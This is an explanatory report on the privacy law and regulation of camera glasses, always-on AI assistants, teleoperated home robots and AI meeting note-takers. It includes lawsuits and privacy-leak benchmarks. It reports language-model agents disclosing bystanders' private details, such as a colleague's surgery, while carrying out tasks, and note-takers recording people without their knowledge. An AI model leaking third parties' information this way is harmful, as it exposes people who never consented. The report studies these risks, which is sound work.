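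When the EDPS examined smart glasses in 2019, it found that lights and sounds were "not efficient" for alerting bystanders in crowded places. The law firm Mills & Reeve noted that the EDPS was already comparing video of people in public places with CCTV that covers public areas. Yet the EDPS's proposals were mild. It asked manufacturers to collect as little data as possible and to invent better ways of informing bystanders. It wanted specific legislation for highly intrusive police uses, such as face recognition in public, but did not press for a law on the glasses themselves, which few people owned at the time.

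By 2026 millions of people wore camera glasses. On 11 May the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, launched an action plan on them, according to MLex's *Connected glasses raise privacy concerns, French privacy watchdog says* (2026). The plan contains no new rules. Besides advising wearers, the CNIL proposed to work out the legal and technical questions with other European regulators, and to involve other French authorities because some of the problems go beyond its powers. It warned that people who can never be sure whether somebody is recording them may begin to censor themselves permanently.

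The G7 compendium followed in June, under the CNIL's presidency of the group. Some of the regulators in it question whether recording lights give people sufficient notice, because the lights have not been tested widely enough in the field. They also point out that several countries prohibit companies from collecting data "just in case" they become useful. That rule would be a problem for an assistant that keeps everything in case its owner later asks about it, at least where a company is the controller.

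*EU privacy regulators eye common approach to risks of AI-enabled smart glasses* (Brandstätter and Howse, 2026) reported in August that the joint European statement was on its way. Without waiting for it, Hamburg's authority published a 53-page study on 10 September, for which it took apart the Ray-Ban Metas and analysed the app's network traffic. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*, the authority found that the glasses' recording light was often too dim to notice and held both wearers and Meta responsible for getting bystanders' permission.

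Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, has also argued that Germany could ban smart glasses entirely under its law on disguised recording devices, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported. The decision is up to the Bundesnetzagentur, which has so far disagreed.

### What is binding, and what regulators have enforced

| Source | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding on controllers, including companies outside the EU that offer services to people there |
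| *Lindqvist* and *Ryneš* | Binding interpretations for national courts and regulators |
| Statement 1/2026 | Guidance |
| G7 compendium | An overview of the regulators' positions |
| CNIL's six good practices | Advice to wearers |
| *The connected gaze* | Research that does not commit the EDPB |

The statement binds no particular company and names no manufacturer, as Rijo (2026) explained in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*. B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026) also describes it as guidance. It still has some force because the national regulators who adopted it can impose fines. A judge could disagree with them, though, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on camera glasses.

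Regulators had enforced very little by then. The compendium's list of what the G7 authorities had done about the glasses includes no fine, order or ban. In September 2024 the British regulator accepted into its testing programme an augmented reality app that helps people remember things and reminds them about tasks and objects around the house. Its most practical involvement was therefore to help a developer build an assistant of this kind. The list also records that the CNIL intended to raise the subject internationally and that the EDPB had commissioned Bruna's study. Italy's authority had sent Meta formal questions, and the British and Irish authorities did the same after the reports from Nairobi. The investigations that Paris prosecutors opened into the filming of women on the street fall under criminal law.

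Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish authority would normally lead any GDPR case about the glasses that affects several countries. Other national authorities can object to its draft decision, and the EDPB then settles the dispute with a decision that, unlike the October statement, is binding.

European regulators do impose large fines in other fields. The Dutch authority recently fined Uber almost €825 million, according to decisions that Europrivacy (2026) republished. A smaller case is more relevant to camera glasses. On 2 October 2026, Norway's authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million over data about people who used the dating app Grindr. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which turned out to be invalid, and the authority held that a company cannot outsource its accountability. Eleven days later, the EDPB took the same position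 on makers who rely on wearers to inform bystanders.

The complaint against Xandr dated from 2020. At that pace, a complaint about camera glasses filed on the day of the EDPB's statement would lead to a fine in 2032.

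## AI assistants and robots that perceive all the time

European regulators can spend years on a complaint about one picture. An always-on AI assistant takes in information about the people near its user every minute, and much of what it keeps is not pictures. Few products on sale in December 2026 work this way all day, but companies already sell parts of such a system in glasses, phones and household robots. AI note-takers, which listen to whole meetings, are already the subject of lawsuits.

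### From a remark at lunch to an email

Nora is having lunch with her colleague Daniel while her assistant listens. He tells her that he is having heart surgery on the 14th, so he can't give a presentation that day.

The microphone turns sound into numbers, typically 16,000 a second at two bytes each, or 115 megabytes an hour. Analysing all of it would drain a small battery, so a simple program on the device first filters out silence and background noise. An assistant that offers help without being asked needs another filter to decide when to speak. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes a system in which one small language model makes that decision and writes the hint, using a profile of the wearer that it builds over many conversations.

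Speech recognition software turns Daniel's words into text, and a language model picks out what might matter later. It might save the note "Daniel: heart surgery on the 14th, can't present". An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or 54 kilobytes of text, roughly one two-thousandth the size of the audio. At four hours of conversation a day, a year of text would take up less space than one hour of audio.

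The software stores each note with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it compares these lists much as face recognition software compares faceprints. If Nora asks a week later who is free to give the presentation, the software can find the note about Daniel even though she didn't mention him. An assistant that can act might then email their manager to suggest a replacement and explain that Daniel will be in hospital.

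Each step can go wrong, and deciding when to speak is especially hard because useful moments are rare. An assistant that decides every ten seconds makes 2,880 decisions in eight hours. Perhaps Nora would welcome help at ten of those moments, and the assistant catches nine. If it also speaks up wrongly in 1 percent of the other cases, it interrupts her about 29 times when she doesn't want help, and only about a quarter of its interruptions are useful. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* points out that a false alarm disturbs everyone in the conversation, including people who never agreed to have the assistant there.

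### What a camera could not do

Someone who had filmed Daniel at lunch would have to decide to show the video to his manager. Nora's assistant could tell the manager about the surgery while doing a chore she had asked for, without Nora or the assistant deciding that the manager should know. Nora might make the same slip, but she would probably remember that Daniel had lowered his voice.

An assistant can also infer and save things that nobody said. If a colleague turns down wine at two dinners and leaves work early for appointments, a language model may infer that she is pregnant, though neither dinner's recording would show this. Laws against eavesdropping protect her words but don't cover a guess based on what she ordered. Memory across days makes such guesses easier because the assistant can combine a remark from March with one from June.

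Many people may also use assistants from the same company. Suppose 5 percent of the population, spread evenly, wears one, and Daniel talks to 20 people a day. The chance that at least one of them is wearing it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The chance is 18 percent if 1 percent of people wear one, and 88 percent if 10 percent do. The company could then hold notes about Daniel in several customers' accounts. Whether it combined them would depend on its own policy, and Daniel would have no account through which to check.

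### What people can buy

In its summary of its 2025 conference, Meta (2025) called glasses the only kind of device that lets an AI "see what you see, hear what you hear" and talk with its user throughout the day. Most features of Meta's glasses still start when the wearer asks for them. Live translation, for which Meta (2026) announced 14 more languages in June, has to process the other person's speech continuously, but only during the conversation the wearer wants translated.

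At its September 2026 conference, Meta presented its new AI agent, Muse, as the centre of its plans. Muse can plan trips, book restaurant tables and order groceries (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*). Meta will add Muse to its smart glasses (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*) and to the Muse Charm, a small keychain device. Meta advertises the Charm, from $299, as a note-taker that also sets reminders and gets tasks done. An agent that can send messages and spend money would then run on a device that hears what people say.

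At the same conference Meta launched its glasses without cameras. The consultancy Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) describes them as Meta's answer to privacy concerns, though they do nothing for Daniel. *VisionClaw*, which describes a prototype agent for smart glasses, predicts that people will get used to always-on sound before always-on video, because microphones use less power and fit into smaller devices. It also reports that many tasks, such as checking a calendar, need no camera. But German and French law protects sound most strictly, so always-on sound may be harder to make legal than always-on video, even though it is easier to build.

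Some phones and earbuds now listen to conversations too. Apple added live translation of face-to-face conversations to some of its AirPods in September 2025. Google's Pixel phones have an optional scam detector that listens to calls from people who are not in the owner's contacts and warns the owner if the caller sounds like a fraudster. Google says the analysis happens on the phone, which saves no audio or transcript and beeps during the call so that the other person knows. Most people would accept the detector's purpose, and it does almost no harm to honest callers.

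Even devices that are supposed to wait for a command have sometimes recorded without one. The owner who sued Meta in October over recordings made without "Hey Meta" wants $5,000 per violation under California's recording law. By 27 November no judge had allowed the case to proceed as a class action, and Meta says it has fixed the problem (Levine (2026), in *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit*).

### Household robots with a person at the controls

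A household robot needs to see to move around. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot priced at $20,000, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. It could do only some chores by itself. For the others, owners could book a session in which a 1X employee controlled the robot remotely and saw the home through its cameras. The company told the Wall Street Journal that owners have to approve each session, and can mark rooms off limits and have people blurred.

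These safeguards resemble what many people want from camera glasses, and a robot can offer them more easily because it stays in one home. Its owner can map the bathroom once, while glasses have to recognise every bathroom they enter. Visitors can easily notice a robot the size of a person, but they may not realise that somebody in another city is looking at them through it. Only the owner approved the session, so a babysitter or a plumber could be watched without having agreed to it.

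The pictures may also be shared more widely. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to a company that labels data for AI training, and some of that company's workers in Venezuela had shared them in private online groups. iRobot said that the testers had agreed in writing to the recording and that the machines had bright green stickers announcing it. Written consent and a clear label did not prevent the pictures from being shared more widely than the testers expected.

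South Korea's rules on moving cameras cover robots used for work, such as delivery robots on pavements. A robot that its owner uses at home is more like Ryneš's camera would have been if it had pointed into his house. European data protection law would probably exempt the owner, but not a company whose employee controls the robot.

### Note-takers in court

AI note-takers transcribe meetings and write summaries. Usually the host switches one on, and it starts once people join. *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that the notice participants get varies by product and that some products let only the host or the subscriber change the settings. A note-taker therefore works like Nora's assistant, except that the conversation has a beginning, an end and a list of participants.

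Otter.ai sends a visible bot into online meetings. Justin Brewer sued the company on 15 August 2025 (*Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025)), and the federal court for the Northern District of California later combined his case with three others. The plaintiffs say Otter recorded people without everyone's consent and used their conversations to train its AI. Otter replied that it only provides a service to the customer who switches it on, which would make it a tool rather than an eavesdropper.

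On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims against Otter.ai to go ahead under federal and Californian wiretapping law and the Illinois law on biometric data, as MLex reported in *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and found that on those allegations Otter could be an eavesdropper because it used the conversations for its own business. *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, goes too far in summarising the decision as a ruling that Otter was an eavesdropper.

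Some plaintiffs suing Otter.ai failed to show that they could expect privacy, according to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026). Clifford Chance adds that they had to give details of what their conversations were about, not just call them "private" or "sensitive." People who sue because software listened to a confidential conversation may therefore have to describe that conversation in a public document.

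Other suits test different versions of the same idea:

| Case | Main allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Software transcribes meetings without other participants knowing | Filed on 30 July 2026 |
| *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI* | Note-taker made voiceprints of people who had not agreed | Filed in December 2025, no ruling on the merits by August 2026 |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Voice agent answering a restaurant's phone kept a caller's data to improve its AI | In a California state court |
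| *Thele v. Google* | Google switched on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed in July 2026 for lack of concrete harm, since amended |

Granola matters most for always-on assistants. It captures sound directly from the user's computer, without a bot in the meeting, and the plaintiffs quote its advertising: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola says it doesn't save the audio, so the case may help settle whether software that keeps only text breaks laws on secret recording. It can alert others with a chat message and a watermark, but both are off by default, according to *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. On some plans, Granola uses anonymised data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The firm doubts the federal claim because federal law requires only one person's consent,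 which the Granola user has given.

Judges disagree about when the company behind a tool counts as an outside listener in cases about AI on the phone, as they do in cases about chat windows. In a case about ConverseNow, whose AI takes phone orders for Domino's, the court looked at whether the company could use the calls for its own purposes, and let the suit proceed (Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025)). Another judge dismissed a federal claim over an AI phone tool used by Heartland, a dental company, and considered improving the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to the service, Inside Class Actions reports. Holland & Knight (2026) concludes that there is no clear rule yet. If courts settle on the ConverseNow approach, a company could considerably reduce its risk by not training on what its assistant hears. In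 *Thele*, the judge wanted to know what personal information Gemini had accessed, which is what someone like Daniel would find hardest to discover (Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

The other people in a meeting sometimes benefit from the note-taker. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, lost her job in February 2025 in an online meeting that Fireflies was transcribing. After she left the call, her colleagues kept talking, and Fireflies later sent her the transcript. One of them hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026, Clifford Chance reports. Many readers will be glad that Fireflies recorded her former colleagues, even though they didn't realise it was doing so.

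Employers reacted faster than the courts. In June 2026 corporate lawyers were already removing AI note-takers before meetings began (PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026)). They had the power to do so, and their reason was legal risk more than privacy, since a transcript can become evidence against the company. Other suggestions include announcements, on-screen banners and asking each participant for consent, with a procedure for latecomers (Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*). These measures could work in a meeting of six but would be harder to apply in a café, where the people being recorded change whenever somebody walks past.

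### How people judge these assistants

Researchers know much more about how people react to cameras than about how they react to always-on assistants. For *SpeechLess* (2026), a paper on assistants that need only very short spoken commands, eight people used Ray-Ban Meta glasses for seven days. They preferred simple controls on the frame and complained that the blinking light meant to show the assistant was listening drew more attention to them. Bystanders would want the light to be noticed, but the people who buy the device dislike the attention, which gives makers a reason to make the light less noticeable.

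The study had only eight participants, far too few to estimate how many wearers feel this way, and all of them were wearers. VisionClaw's developers say that responsible use needs separate studies of how other people perceive such agents. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* has an even larger gap. Its developers trained the system partly on synthetic conversations and also used recordings of real meetings, whose participants had agreed to research on meetings but not to a study of an assistant that helps one of them. They leave it to whoever deploys the system to get other people's consent, set rules for informing them, and limit how long the profile is kept.

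In the survey by Wang and colleagues, bystanders were much more willing to accept camera glasses in a work meeting than in the other five situations, which may help explain why AI note-takers spread through offices first. But the survey was about cameras, and colleagues who accept a recording of a meeting might still object to an assistant that remembers their remarks for years and combines them.

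Whether people should trust an assistant also depends on whether it can judge what to keep private. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in situations where sharing a piece of information would be inappropriate, such as summarising a meeting for someone who was not supposed to learn part of what the others had discussed. In cases where people would have held private information back, GPT-4 revealed it 39 percent of the time and ChatGPT 57 percent. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models as agents that write emails and messages for a user. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 percent of cases and Llama 3 in about 39 percent. The models did much better when asked directly whether sharing the information was acceptable.

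*CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, comes closest to Nora's assistant. The researchers invented users with more than 100 personal details each and gave models tasks for which some details were necessary and others inappropriate. GPT-5 wrongly disclosed 0.1 percent of the details after one task, 9.6 percent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 percent when it did each task five times. An assistant that makes few mistakes in a single email can therefore reveal a good deal over a year. Telling models to be careful did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

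All these tests used artificial situations and older models than people use now, and better models may well leak less. *CIMemories* also covers only details about the user. The user can at least notice a leak and complain, but Daniel may never see the email about his surgery.

### Fading fear, lasting objection or resignation

Ambrose of ITIF sees the bans and complaints as a stage in what the think tank calls a tech panic cycle. *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), by ITIF's Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, describes how critics raise alarms about a new technology and fear spreads, then fades as people get used to the product. Besides cameras and camera phones, Ambrose points to police body cameras, which met opposition in the 2010s before opinion largely shifted.

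Body cameras are a helpful but peculiar example, because they can protect the person being filmed when the footage may show that an officer lied. Cameras and camera phones became ordinary partly because people made rules for them, such as bans on filming in changing rooms. Glass left the market before people relaxed about it, so counting only the devices that survived makes the pattern of people getting used to new cameras look more reliable than it is.

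Contextual integrity leads to a different forecast. If people object because information goes to the wrong recipient, they should object again whenever that happens, however familiar the device. Ring had sold doorbells for years when its Search Party advertisement upset owners in 2026, and smart speakers were familiar by 2019, when owners learned that contractors were listening. These cases fit contextual integrity better than a fear of novelty. The theory's weakness is that norms change, so anyone who finds that an objection has faded can say that the norm must have moved. The forecast is testable only if someone writes down in advance which flows of information they expect people to keep rejecting.

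People may also stop objecting because they think objecting is useless. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American adults and found that 58 percent wanted control over what marketers learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little. Draper and Turow later called this "digital resignation" and argued that companies encourage it. Several of Denning's café customers in Seattle were indifferent to camera glasses because cameras were already everywhere. Their indifference could be acceptance or resignation, and asking people only whether they are worried would not distinguish the two.

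Giving people an effortless way to refuse would:

| Observation | Fear fades with familiarity | Objection depends on norms | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints after ten years | Few everywhere | Still common where an assistant breaks a setting's norms | Few everywhere |
| People who use a free, one-tap refusal | Few everywhere | Many in a clinic, few in a street | Many, including people who never complained |
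| Response to news of a hidden use | Brief | Strong, even to a familiar device | Little surprise and little protest |

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most users refused. They had put up with the tracking for years, so their silence had not meant approval. Refusing took only one tap on their own phone. A bystander who has to approach a stranger to object to an always-on assistant is in a much harder position, so a lack of complaints about these assistants would be even weaker evidence of approval.

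### Proposals and where they break down

Processing on the device keeps raw sound and pictures off the company's servers, and Google's scam detector shows that it can work for a narrow task. On-device processing uses more battery and usually a weaker model, so a general assistant may misunderstand more of what it hears. It also doesn't protect people from what the assistant does with the information, since Nora's assistant could do all its listening on her phone and still email the manager.

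A short buffer deletes the raw recording after seconds or minutes, as loop recording does, so nobody can check a disputed note against what was said. It also protects people much less than it appears to if the assistant has already written down the substance, because text takes up so little space that nobody needs to delete it. To protect Daniel, the time limit has to cover notes and conclusions as well as sound, which removes part of what people would buy the assistant for.

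Another option is to make the assistant switch off automatically in private situations or sensitive places. Wang and colleagues describe PrivacEye, a research system that infers from the wearer's eye movements that a situation is private and closes a mechanical shutter over the camera. Unlike a software setting, a closed shutter is visible to bystanders. But the system responds to the wearer's behaviour, so it may leave the camera on when the wearer is relaxed and the person opposite is not. Switching off by location requires an accurate list of sensitive places and fails when a private conversation happens somewhere ordinary, as Daniel's did.

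Bystanders could broadcast their privacy preferences, as in the research systems I-Pic and Cardea, but makers can ignore these signals until a rule requires them to comply. For sound, an assistant would have to match each preference to a voice, which may require a voiceprint of the person who wants to be left alone. The system would treat people who don't know about it, or who have left their phone at home, as having no objection.

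An assistant could also run only when its wearer turns it on. *The Pen* (2026) presents an ear-worn assistant that its wearer uses for limited periods, unlike Mirai, an always-on wearable. People nearby are more likely to understand a device when its use has a clear start and finish. But the device would miss whatever happened before the wearer switched it on, so it couldn't give many of the reminders that makers of always-on assistants promise, and those makers would lose the feature that sets their product apart.

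Outside audits could test whether devices do what their makers promise. The Hamburg regulator took apart the Ray-Ban Metas and analysed their app's traffic, but that kind of inspection shows what leaves the device but little about what happens on the company's servers. An auditor would need access to the servers, logs of what the assistant inferred and sent, and the right to publish findings. Small makers might struggle to pay for such audits. A software update can make an audit out of date, so a regulator would have to repeat it after each major change.

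Limiting what the assistant remembers about people who don't use it is the most direct way to address Daniel's problem. A strict version would delete every note about him after a day unless he agreed to a longer period. Nora would then lose harmless notes, such as his children's names or the date he promised to return her book. A finer rule would keep what concerns her and drop the rest, so the assistant would remember that Daniel can't present on the 14th but not why. However, a language model would have to apply that rule, and the tests described above suggest that models are unreliable at this kind of judgement.

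Letting Daniel see or delete what the assistant holds about him is also difficult in practice. Some notes will refer to him only as "the colleague with the heart condition", so to find them all, the software would have to link them to him, creating a more complete file on him than it had before he asked. Deleting notes automatically after a fixed time avoids this, because the software doesn't need to identify whom they describe.
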